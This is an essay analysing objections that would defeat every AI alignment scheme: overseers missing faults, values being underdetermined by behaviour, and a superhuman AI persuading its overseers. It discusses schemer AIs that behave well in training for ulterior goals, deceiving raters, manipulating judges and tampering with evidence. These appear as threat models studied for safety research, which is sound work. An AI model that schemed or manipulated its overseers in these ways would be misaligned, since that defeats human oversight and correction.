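# Objections That Would Defeat Every AI Alignment Method, and What Follows from Them

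## What it means to say that an objection proves too much

AI alignment means getting an artificial intelligence to do what its developers intend and not to act against them. An *alignment scheme* is a proposed method for doing this. In the most familiar scheme, an AI writes several answers to a question, people score them, and training adjusts the AI to write more answers like those that scored well. Other schemes have two AIs argue in front of a human judge, have researchers inspect the computations inside a model, or train the model on a written list of principles.

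One objection to the ratings scheme is that raters can only mark down the faults they notice. A system far more capable than its raters can produce work with faults they will not notice, so training will reward work that looks good over work that is good. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares this to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that people could still read and understand what models produced, and that many of the methods then in use would not work the same way once people could not.

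This objection is serious, but it applies to more than ratings. If a debate replaces the ratings, the judge still has to tell which AI argued honestly. If researchers inspect the model's internals, someone has to decide whether the inspection found everything. If the model is given a list of principles, someone has to check that it follows them. The person who does this judging, alone or with help from an AI, is an *overseer*. It is hard to think of a scheme without one, since somebody has to decide that the system is fit to switch on. So the objection, if sound, defeats every alignment method. An objection that would do this is a *universal objection*.

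Universal objections come up often because researchers review a proposed scheme by trying to describe a case in which it would fail. (The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, turned this into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker".) This is a good habit, since a failure found on paper does very little harm. But a universal objection gives the proposer no reason to prefer any other scheme, and the proposer will often reply that it "proves too much". That reply is much older than AI and less decisive than it sounds.

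### Gaunilo's island

An argument *proves too much* if accepting it would also commit us to something known or agreed to be false. The standard example is Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. Anselm defined God as a being so great that nothing greater can be conceived. Even a person who doubts that God exists understands this definition, he argued, so the being exists at least in the doubter's understanding. If it existed only there, we could conceive of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality as well. But by definition nothing greater can be conceived, so God exists in reality.

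Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, answered with a parallel argument about an island (Gaunilo and Anselm, *In Behalf of the Fool*). People tell of a lost island, richer and more excellent than any other land. Anyone who hears the description understands it, so the island exists in the hearer's understanding. It is more excellent to exist in reality too, and if the island did not, any real land would surpass it. Therefore the island exists. Gaunilo wrote that if a man offered him this proof in earnest, he would not know who was the greater fool, himself for accepting it or the man for thinking he had proved anything.

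The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* compares the two arguments premise by premise. They have the same logical form, so either both are valid or neither is. If both are valid, a defender of Anselm has to find a premise that is true of God and false of the island. Anselm thought there was a difference, and promised to find the lost island for anyone who could fit his reasoning to it. Alvin Plantinga later suggested that the difference might be that there is no greatest possible island, because one can always add more palm trees, whereas knowledge has a maximum, which is knowing everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that past a certain point more palm trees just overcrowd the island, and that the parody could instead use the highest score in a test that has a maximum score.

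### What the charge establishes

If Gaunilo's parody works, the next question is what it shows about Anselm's argument. In *On Proving Too Much*, Moti Mizrahi notes that philosophers had written very little on this question, most of it in the nineteenth century, and distinguishes three things the charge of proving too much might mean.

Saying that an argument proves too much can mean that one of its premises is false. If the argument is valid, a parallel argument with the same form is valid too. The parallel argument's conclusion is obviously false, so it must have a false premise, and so must the original. The charge can also mean that the argument's form is invalid. If both arguments have true premises, the parallel argument has true premises and a false conclusion, which no valid argument can have, so both are invalid. On a third, weaker reading, the premises give the conclusion some support,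 but that support cannot be conclusive because the same kind is available for something implausible.

Both of the stronger readings contain a step that Mizrahi passes over rather quickly. A premise about an island can be false while the parallel premise about God is true, and Anselm and Plantinga tried to use this difference to answer the objection. The objection succeeds only if whatever makes the parallel premise false also makes the original false, or at least if nobody has better grounds for one than for the other.

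A patient knows far less about surgery than a surgeon does and will not notice most of the surgeon's mistakes. By the reasoning of the overseer objection, no patient could ever have good grounds for relying on a surgeon, which is false. The objection may rest on a false premise, since overseers can penalize faults they do not see by judging results, just as a novice who cannot find a grandmaster's bad move can still see who won. Its form may be at fault, if it moves from "the system could hide its faults" to "the system will". Or it may only be overconfident, giving a real reason for worry that falls short of a refutation. These diagnoses call for different repairs, and the surgeon example does not show which is right.

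It is also easy to confuse the fallacy, which is having an argument that proves too much, with the technique of pointing this out. Scott Alexander's blog post *Proving Too Much* (2013) at first described the fallacy as something one does when challenging an argument. When a reader asked how such a good technique could be a fallacy, Alexander agreed that the wording was muddled. He likes the technique because it can dispose of an argument with complicated premises in about five seconds, without anyone having to sort them out.

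The technique is quick, but as another of Alexander's readers observed, it shows that an argument has a flaw without showing where the flaw is. This hardly mattered to Gaunilo, who wanted to block a proof and did not need to show that God does not exist. A researcher defending a scheme is in a worse position, because defeating the overseer objection removes one reason to think that human ratings will fail but gives no reason to think they will work.

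### One side's absurdity is the other side's discovery

The charge also requires that the argument imply something both sides recognise as false. J. W. Gilbart wrote in 1857, in a passage that Mizrahi quotes, that the argument must lead to further points "that neither of the disputants admit to be true". The comments under Alexander's post include an example that would fail this requirement in a dispute with a communist. One reader took it as plainly absurd that prostitution driven by poverty should count against private property, and another replied that communists had been making exactly that argument for a couple of centuries.

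Philosophers describe this situation with the saying "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens." Modus ponens is the inference from *A* and *A → B* (if A, then B) to *B*. Modus tollens is the inference from *A → B* and *¬B* (not B) to *¬A*. Both are valid, and both use the same conditional. Two people can therefore agree that *A* implies *B* and still disagree about whether to accept *B* or reject *A*.

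Gwern Branwen's essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects dozens of cases, and the clearest is a pair from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Suppose x² = 2 has a fractional solution, p/q. Then p² = 2q². The number of times 2 divides p² is even, and the number of times it divides 2q² is odd, so some whole number is both even and odd. Mathematicians conclude that there is no such fraction. Now suppose x² = −1 has a solution, i. It cannot be positive or negative, since its square would then be positive, and it cannot be zero. So there is a number that is not positive, negative or zero. Here mathematicians kept the supposition, which led to the complex numbers. You cannot tell from the form of the two arguments which strange result to reject and which to accept.

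When an objection applies to every alignment scheme, the critic and the proposer can agree that if it is sound, no scheme can work. The critic accepts the objection and concludes that no scheme can work. The proposer finds that conclusion absurd and therefore rejects the objection. The proposer's reply depends on whether the conclusion really is absurd.

Plenty of informed people think *N* is false. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies looked sufficient, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. But a post entitled *The Control Problem* and the discussion beneath it contain an argument against "any formal alignment scheme", whatever its details. Perhaps most tellingly,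 *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence* tries to prove that an aligned AI far beyond human ability is at least logically possible, because its impossibility had until then been "a live possibility". Commenters disputed the proof. If people are still arguing over whether *N* is false as a matter of pure logic, nobody can take its falsehood for granted when refuting an objection. A proposer who says "that would sink every scheme, so it proves too much" has so far expressed dislike of the conclusion without showing that it is false.

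### The parity test

The solution is to look for a different consequence that the critic also rejects. The *parity test* does this by applying the same argument to a case whose answer is known and checking whether it gives a false result.

Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, worked out the logic of such comparisons. They treat an argument from analogy as an argument about arguments, with the claim that two arguments share an underlying structure, so both are good or both are bad. It is naturally used when each side in a dispute finds the other's considerations irrelevant or question-begging. It settles the dispute only if both sides agree that the arguments are alike and that the comparison argument is good (or bad). A difference between the cases defeats the analogy only if it affects whether the argument works.

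*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2022) tests the standard argument that advanced AI threatens human existence by replacing AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them goals that match human ones. A corporation devoted purely to revenue may be useful for a while before it does blatant harm. Corporations are also more capable than individual people and can accumulate power. The argument therefore implies that corporations will cause a catastrophe, but hardly anyone thinks they will destroy humanity, although they do cause problems. One can reply that corporations consist of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough. Grace answers that the original argument must then mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

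That seems right, so the test should usually produce an argument with an extra premise, which can then be checked. (Grace still regarded existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern.) In the case of the overseer objection, a critic will say that surgeons are a bad comparison, because patients have other surgeons to consult and a record of who survived. That is a fair reply, but the objection now has to be that overseers fail when they cannot check results and have no independent expert to consult. This is more plausible than the original, but it may no longer apply to every alignment method, because a scheme that supplied independent experts would at least be an attempt at an answer. The critic can make the objection universal again by adding that no such experts could exist for a superhuman AI, but would then need to defend that claim.

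A second example concerns the worry, examined by Joe Carlsmith, that training might produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well in training for the sake of some ulterior goal. The argument is that many more goals would lead an AI to behave well for such a reason than would lead it to do so honestly, so, other things equal, one should expect a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, built what they called a structurally identical argument about ordinary machine learning. Far more functions fit a set of training examples and go wrong elsewhere than fit them and go right elsewhere, so by the same reasoning one should expect trained networks to be useless on anything new. Their example was a network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. Roughly 10^430,096,561 different functions get all 992 right,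 and the share of these that do even tolerably on the rest is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet trained networks do generalise to sums they have not seen.

A defender of the counting argument can answer the parody in two ways, and Belrose and Pope anticipated one of them. First, someone who thinks an AI's goals are more basic than its behaviour can count goals and decline to count functions, which would break the parity between the argument and the parody. Belrose and Pope spend much of the essay arguing against that picture of goals. Second, a defender can say that it was quite reasonable to expect failure on new cases before anyone had looked. Many people did expect it, as Belrose and Pope point out. The parody would then show only that evidence can overturn a counting argument. That is Mizrahi's weak reading of the charge, and it falls well short of the claim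 in Belrose and Pope's title.

### What exactly fails, and where

Before testing a universal objection it helps to know what it asserts, because "no scheme works" can mean several things. Let *s* stand for a scheme, *w* for a situation the scheme might face, and *F(s, w)* for "scheme *s* fails in situation *w*". The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". An ordinary objection to a particular scheme *s₀* has this form:

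∃w F(s₀, w): this scheme fails somewhere.

Universal objections come in two forms, which look alike in English and differ in the order of the symbols:

∀s ∃w F(s, w): every scheme fails in some situation or other.

∃w ∀s F(s, w): there is one situation in which every scheme fails.

If a single situation defeats every scheme, then every scheme fails somewhere, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose one scheme looks for faults in the AI's behaviour and another looks for them in its internal workings. In situation 1, the AI's faults show up in its behaviour but nobody can make sense of its internals, so only the first scheme works. In situation 2, the AI behaves impeccably whenever people are watching but its internals are easy to read, so only the second scheme works.

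| | Situation 1: visible faults, unreadable internals | Situation 2: hidden faults, readable internals |
|---|---|---|
| Train on human ratings | works | fails |
| Inspect the internals | fails | works |

Every scheme in the table fails in at least one of the two situations, but neither situation defeats every scheme. Developers who knew which situation they were in would choose a scheme that works there.

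The overseers might not know, in which case the obvious step is to try both schemes at once. That combination is a third scheme with its own row. Whether that row contains a failure depends on whether the overseers can tell which of two conflicting verdicts to believe. A critic who says that *every* scheme fails somewhere has to cover that row too, along with the rows for schemes nobody has invented, so counterexamples to the known proposals are not enough, however many there are.

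The overseer objection at its strongest describes an AI so far beyond its overseers that they can judge nothing it does and nothing that anybody tells them about it. Even if every alignment scheme fails in that situation, it doesn't follow that alignment will fail in practice. That conclusion also requires that developers will end up in that situation, without first passing through a stage at which a scheme could have worked.

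### Three conclusions one might draw

People draw three different conclusions from a universal objection that has survived all this in some form. The *impossibility reading* is that no alignment scheme can work. The *redirection reading* is that effort should move from alignment to other measures, such as not building the system. The *miscalibration reading* is that the standard was wrong, because nothing could meet it.

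The first two often appear together. In the most pessimistic of several scenarios Anthropic thought possible, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and Anthropic inferred that in that case nobody should develop very advanced AI. But one can recommend redirection without believing in impossibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the best-known pessimists about AI, opened *AGI Ruin* (2022) by denying that any of the many difficulties it lists was impossible in principle to solve. Yudkowsky thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that really work. Yudkowsky's objection is that we don't have that textbook, so proving that aligned superintelligence is possible would not refute it.

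Deciding among the readings requires asking what each objection assumes, what it yields under a parity test, and which of the three conclusions then remains. The miscalibration reading deserves particular suspicion because only it lets the proposer carry on as before. Sometimes it is plainly correct. An objection may require the overseer to catch every fault, but no patient holds a surgeon to that standard, and a scheme that fails it may still be well worth using. Yet falling short of a standard can be unsafe even when nothing can meet it. If no bridge could stand on a certain stretch of riverbank, an engineer would tell people not to build there rather than conclude that the load requirements were too strict.

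## The objection that behaviour never settles what a person values

Many alignment schemes need an AI to work out what people want from what they do. A common objection is that no amount of such evidence can be enough, because people often fall short of their own goals. The same behaviour might come from one set of values pursued badly or from quite different values pursued well. The objection applies however developers collect the evidence, since ratings, corrections, demonstrations and instructions are all behaviour.

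Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made the objection precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a *reward function* from someone's actions. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it.

### Five explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person using three objects. The *policy*, π, lists what the person would do in every situation. The *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants. The *planner*, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it captures how the person gets from wants to actions, including foresight, forgetfulness and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The observer knows the whole policy from the start, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of data.

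Suppose Ruth leaves biscuits alone when they are in the cupboard and eats them when they are on her desk. At least five planner and reward pairs produce this policy. Each cell in the two middle columns gives the reward for leaving the biscuits, then the reward for eating them.

| Explanation | Cupboard (leave, eat) | Desk (leave, eat) | How Ruth chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | takes the better action, except that she always eats biscuits within reach |
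| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | takes the action with the higher immediate reward |
| Minimising | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | takes the action with the lower immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | leaves them in the cupboard and eats them at the desk, whatever the rewards |
| Weak will, reversed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | takes the worse action, except that she always eats biscuits within reach |

All five explanations fit everything Ruth does, but they have different implications for how to help her. Most people would pick weak will, and an assistant that accepted that explanation would move the biscuits to the cupboard. If Ruth is greedy, she is already doing as well as she can and needs no help. If she is minimising, she loses a point every time, and the assistant should get her to eat from the cupboard and ignore the desk. If she is indifferent, nothing the assistant does matters to her. If the reversed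 explanation is right, the assistant would help her most by keeping her desk well stocked with biscuits.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the greedy, minimising and indifferent pairs degenerate, and anyone can construct them for any policy. Their first theorem is more general. For every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Ruth's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything at all.

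A result adapted from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows how badly an assistant could do if behaviour doesn't settle what a person values. *Regret* is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would have earned. Whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, in a single choice between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. If one action is worth 1 and the other −1, an assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1, and no other rule can guarantee less.

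### Why the simplest explanation is no better

The obvious response is that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation, since some of these are silly. This preference, known as Occam's razor, usually solves this kind of problem in learning, so Armstrong and Mindermann checked whether it would work here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out (its Kolmogorov complexity).

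A program can get the policy from any pair that fits in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the degenerate pairs consist of little more than the policy. The greedy one adds only the instructions "give 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else" and "take the highest reward". These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The reversed explanation is about as simple as weak will, because two minus signs turn one into the other, so we cannot distinguish what Ruth wants from its exact opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

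Both results assume a programming language in which operations like "negate this" and "find the largest" are short. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the right answer about Ruth, but they would have to know the answer already. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. It would have to include a lot of detail about a person's biases. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also depend on who gave it. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which answers to certain gambling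 puzzles are rational, sometimes changing their minds when they hear an argument. The sensible explanation therefore seems to need information that the policy does not contain.

The conjecture would be false if the shortest program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour works by first representing what she wants and then adding her mistakes. Any program for the greedy explanation, which contains the policy, would then also contain the sensible explanation and be slightly longer. Nobody knows whether people work this way. Even if they do, the problem of telling wants from their opposites would remain, because the reversed explanation would differ from the sensible one by only two minus signs, and changing the programming language can reverse which of the two is shorter.

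Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation of behaviour can supply them. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Asking Ruth would not settle the question, because her answer is more behaviour. If she says the next morning that she wishes she had left the biscuits alone, most of us would count this against the greedy explanation, but the greedy explanation still fits if we add a reward for complaining.

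Inferring what someone values from what happens inside their head also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and decides to call. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read the program in Alice's head and found it estimating her chances from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would be assuming that the part labelled "cards" represents cards. Researchers who inspect an AI's internals to find out what it wants have to make a similar assumption.

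### Emeralds, electric charge and long addition

People can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true even when the data fit several. Hume pointed out that past regularities never prove that the future will resemble the past. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats his argument as the older, philosophical version of the "no free lunch" theorems about learning algorithms. Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined in 2100 to be blue.

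Geologists have learned a lot about emeralds even though philosophers still disagree about what justifies preferring simple hypotheses. Daniel Herrmann has argued that learning theory supports algorithms that favour the most complex hypotheses just as well as those that favour simple ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) disagree in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, though they too regard the case for simplicity as practical rather than as a proof that simple hypotheses are truer.

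This comparison is less reassuring about values than it looks. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about 2100, so we can wait and see which is right, but the five explanations of Ruth make the same predictions about everything she does. A closer comparison from physics is swapping the words "positive" and "negative" for electric charge throughout. All the predictions stay the same, and physicists do not care which version they use, because they use the theory as a whole. But someone who wants to help Ruth do better than she manages on her own will keep the reward function and discard the planner, so how an explanation separates the two matters a great deal.

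Arithmetic is a better comparison. Saul Kripke, developing an argument he found in Wittgenstein, asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "+", when all the sums they have done so far also fit a rule that gives the answer 5 once the numbers get large. Even a record of every sum the person would ever do would not settle the question, because people make mistakes. A child who doesn't carry might mean addition and make a mistake, or might mean some other operation and perform it correctly. Ruth's case raises the same problem about a reward rather than a meaning. Yet teachers who mark arithmetic homework are usually right about what the children were trying to do.

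Concluding from this structure that nobody can learn what a person values proves too much, because it would also mean that people can't work out what others want, which they do constantly. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point themselves. They note that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, and argue that since people often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

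### Whether reality corrects wrong values

Item 21 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to think that values differ from beliefs. When a system has a wrong belief, reality "hits back" at its predictions, and training corrects the error. Nothing similar corrects a system whose goals match the training signal on the cases tried but diverge from it elsewhere. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors very strictly for leaving descendants, and the resulting abilities eventually took people to the Moon, but people did not go on pursuing the goal of leaving descendants. Item 22 adds that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training tends to find, but that good values have no such core.

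Yudkowsky is right that an observer cannot use prediction errors to choose among explanations of what Ruth wants if those explanations make the same predictions. But the observer can use them after assuming something about Ruth. Suppose that how much she wants biscuits does not depend on where they are. Then a greedy Ruth would do the same thing at the desk as at the cupboard, and so would a minimising Ruth. The real Ruth does not, so both explanations fail. Suppose also that she wants something and usually gets it when nothing is tempting her. This rules out the indifferent and reversed explanations, leaving weak will. Each assumption is modest, but none of them follows from her behaviour.

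Item 21, however, is mainly about motivation. An AI could know exactly what Ruth wants and have no inclination to bring it about. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has no bearing on that, and neither does the comparison with emeralds or arithmetic, since one can learn the colour of emeralds without coming to care about them. A scheme that inferred values correctly would still have to get the AI to act on them.

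Language models have made inferring people's values look easier than it did in 2017. They train on an enormous number of stories and arguments in which people give in to temptation, regret it and make excuses, so they absorb many of the assumptions that people share. Training also corrects wrong predictions about how people would describe Ruth. But Armstrong's later post *preferences as an instinctive stance* separates predicting people from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them. Somebody still has to decide that what people would ordinarily say Ruth wants should count as what she wants. That decision has its own risk, described in item 20 on Yudkowsky's list. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, and the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors.

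### What can be recovered, and on what assumptions

Much of the research since then (and some from before) asks how much behaviour reveals once one makes a particular assumption. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked this out for several kinds of data, supposing an unlimited supply of each. One standard assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often and make costly mistakes more rarely than cheap ones. Demonstrations by such a person still leave some ambiguity, of which the best-known kind is *potential shaping*:

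R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, γ the rate at which the person discounts the future, and Φ any assignment of numbers to states. Ignoring discounting, if a walker gains 5 points on entering a park and loses 5 on leaving, their best route home is the same as it would be without the points. An observer therefore cannot tell from the walker's behaviour whether the points exist.

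This ambiguity does no harm if the aim is to find the best route in the same town, but it can do a lot in a place where actions have different consequences. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from demonstrations in one environment may be practically unconstrained in another that works differently. Their proof depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, and so can asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour. If those people are Boltzmann-rational, their comparisons determine the reward for everything that can actually happen. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one option is than another.

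Economists have studied the same problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that any behaviour can be fitted perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If someone takes the bus nine days in ten and walks otherwise, the estimated reward is log 0.9, or about −0.11, for the bus and log 0.1, or about −2.30, for walking. This is more or less the greedy explanation again. It ignores the possibility that the passenger hates the bus and takes it only to get to work. Experiments that change people's circumstances can narrow down the possible rewards, and some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the behaviour.

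All this assumes that the planner is known. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner as well. They simulated agents moving around small mazes, some of them short-sighted, impatient or overconfident, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned while also inferring what they wanted. Acting on the inferred wants would collect an average of 86.4% of the available reward when the network started out as an imitation of a perfect planner, which amounts to assuming that the agents were roughly competent, and 2.6% when it did not.

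The network without the assumption still predicted better. For agents that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves in mazes with rearranged walls, against 63.6% for the network that started with the assumption. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem well, because the better predictor had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. A different assumption, that the observer already knows what the agents want in some of the mazes, gave 89.5%. The agents were simulated and the researchers chose their biases, so these figures are little evidence of how well the method would work on people.

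Bias can make it easier to infer what a person values. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), describe a situation where a rational agent stays away from a dangerous hole whichever prize it prefers, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize they prefer, which reveals their preference.

How much an observer can infer about a person's values from their choices depends on the exact assumption about how the person chooses. Two results in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) show this for people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best, but no method is guaranteed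 to recover how much the person values the others. If the choices instead become Boltzmann-rational over time, the observer can recover the full reward function, apart from an arbitrary constant, by counting the person's choices.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can tell that someone is biased. Suppose a diner notices only half of the good meals she has. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased diner in a town where every restaurant is good half as often, so nobody who sees only where she eats can tell the two apart. Confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to detect. If the observer makes one option fail repeatedly, a biased person keeps going back to it after an unbiased person would have given up. In simulations, 16 failures separated the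 two types almost completely. The same test can't detect the bias of the diner who overlooks good meals. Biechy and colleagues add that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users and that nobody should fabricate outcomes to run such a test.

### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2015 that better data and faster computers will not make the assumptions unnecessary. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

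A more accurate model of a human expert is always better if the AI only has to match the expert. But even a perfectly accurate model reproduces the expert's mistakes, so an AI that has to outperform the expert also needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. A more accurate model does not provide that information. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". A crude model of error has been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

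Christiano also thought that progress in cognitive science might show that the question was badly posed. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) takes roughly that view, arguing that people construct their preferences as they go, out of memory, social context and their sense of who they are. If so, there may be no single reward function behind Ruth's behaviour, and it would be a mistake to reject an alignment scheme for failing to find one. The assumptions would still be needed, because an AI could still do things that she would hate, but they would not have to identify a single reward function.

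For some purposes, an AI may not need to learn much about what a person values. In the introduction to the list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky says he is not asking for AIs that share exact human values, and he would count alignment as solved if there were any survivors. An AI can infer that Ruth would rather not die even if it cannot tell how she feels about biscuits. The worry about a powerful system pursuing a reward it has learned slightly wrongly is a separate one, about proxies.

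The theorem rules out learning what people value from their behaviour only when we assume nothing about how they choose. People make such assumptions when they work out what others value. A critic who uses the theorem against a particular scheme has to show that the scheme's assumptions are missing or false. The scheme's proposer should state those assumptions and test them on cases where we already know what somebody wants, as Shah and colleagues did with their mazes.

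## The objection that a smart enough AI could persuade its overseers of anything

An AI might know what people want and still plan to do something else. Overseers can only find this out by observing what it does and says, and a smart enough AI could use that contact to persuade them to approve of it. Item 36 of Yudkowsky's list, on MIRI's website, gives the strongest form of this worry. Someone from the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics they have never heard of. We are in a similar position with our own minds, since we can describe hypnosis, psychosis and optical illusions but understand rather little of the mechanisms behind them. An AI that understood those mechanisms much better could defeat an overseer by a method the overseer would not understand even if someone explained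 every step.

Such a method would be harder to guard against than ordinary deception. Learning how a confidence trick works makes people less likely to fall for it, but they cannot learn to spot a trick they are unable to understand. Yudkowsky claims that a much better player wins in complicated domains that the other side understands poorly, and that human minds are one of these domains. He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe.

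### Which schemes have a judge to persuade

Like the worry that overseers will miss faults, this objection applies to any scheme in which a person reaches a verdict after seeing an AI's output, whether that is an answer to rate, a debate or a second AI's review of the first one's work. Item 18 of the list makes the general point that a reward that humans control is never a fully reliable measure of good behaviour, because an AI can also get it by deceiving them.

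Some schemes have no person to persuade. The program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and the rules decided who had won, so no argument could change the result. Persuasion also has no effect on programs that check mathematical proofs. Nor does the objection apply to schemes whose overseers make all their decisions before the powerful system runs. So the objection isn't quite universal, but neither kind of scheme is much use on its own for a general-purpose AI. Somebody has to decide which theorems would make a system safe, and overseers who never look at a system's behaviour will not find out about their mistakes. Reading the AI's internals is an intermediate case, because the AI does not write them for an audience, but another AI may have to explain them.

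### What the objection assumes

A critic who rejects a particular scheme on these grounds assumes that an AI's power to persuade has no limit, or at least none low enough to protect the overseers. The critic also assumes that the AI will have this power while the scheme is in use, and that it is already trying to manipulate the overseers. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true.

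The objection depends on there being no limit to how persuasive an AI can be. Similar reasoning about attackers would rule out encryption. RSA, a widely used cipher, is secure only because nobody knows an efficient way to find the prime factors of a very large number. An attacker with unlimited computing power could read every message, so by the critic's reasoning RSA was never worth using. Cryptographers estimate how much computing power a real attacker has and choose the key length accordingly. A scheme can therefore work against the opponents it will meet even if an unlimited opponent would defeat it. But this comparison gives the proposer of an alignment method only limited support. Cryptographers can base their estimates on decades of attempts at factoring, and nobody has comparable evidence about how much cleverness it takes to corrupt a human judge.

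This objection often begs the question by assuming that the AI is already trying to manipulate people. Many schemes act on the AI throughout its training and aim to produce a system with no wish to manipulate anyone, so assuming that the system is hostile means assuming that the scheme has already failed. This reply doesn't work for schemes meant to confine or catch an AI that has already turned against its overseers, since those schemes have to cope with a hostile AI.

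A weaker version of the objection doesn't assume the AI is hostile. If people reward answers that convince them, training will strengthen whatever makes answers convincing, whether or not the AI planned to manipulate anyone. This seems right to me about any scheme that trains on a person's verdicts, but it makes the danger more gradual. An ability that training builds up this way should usually pass through a clumsy stage, when overseers have some chance of noticing it.

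### Whether research ability comes first

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argued that an AI with roughly human strengths and weaknesses would become superhuman at research and at persuasion at around the same time, and that either could come first. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who seems to expect that by the time AIs are useful enough to change the world's prospects, they will manipulate people so well that there is no point in making the AIs debate each other.

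Developers can also influence whether AIs get good at research or persuasion first. If they want research, they will train AIs mainly on it, give them tools built for it and have many AIs work on it together, whereas an AI trying to manipulate the judge of a debate will often work alone. Christiano also weakly expects AIs to have a natural advantage in research, because it is so far from anything human minds are adapted to, while people have presumably had much more practice at persuading one another. If this is right, there may be a period in which AIs do better alignment research than people can and people can still judge arguments about it. Christiano does not expect this period to last. He accepts in the same post that AIs will eventually be wildly superhuman, and that an AI might tamper with evidence in ways people could not recognise however long they looked.

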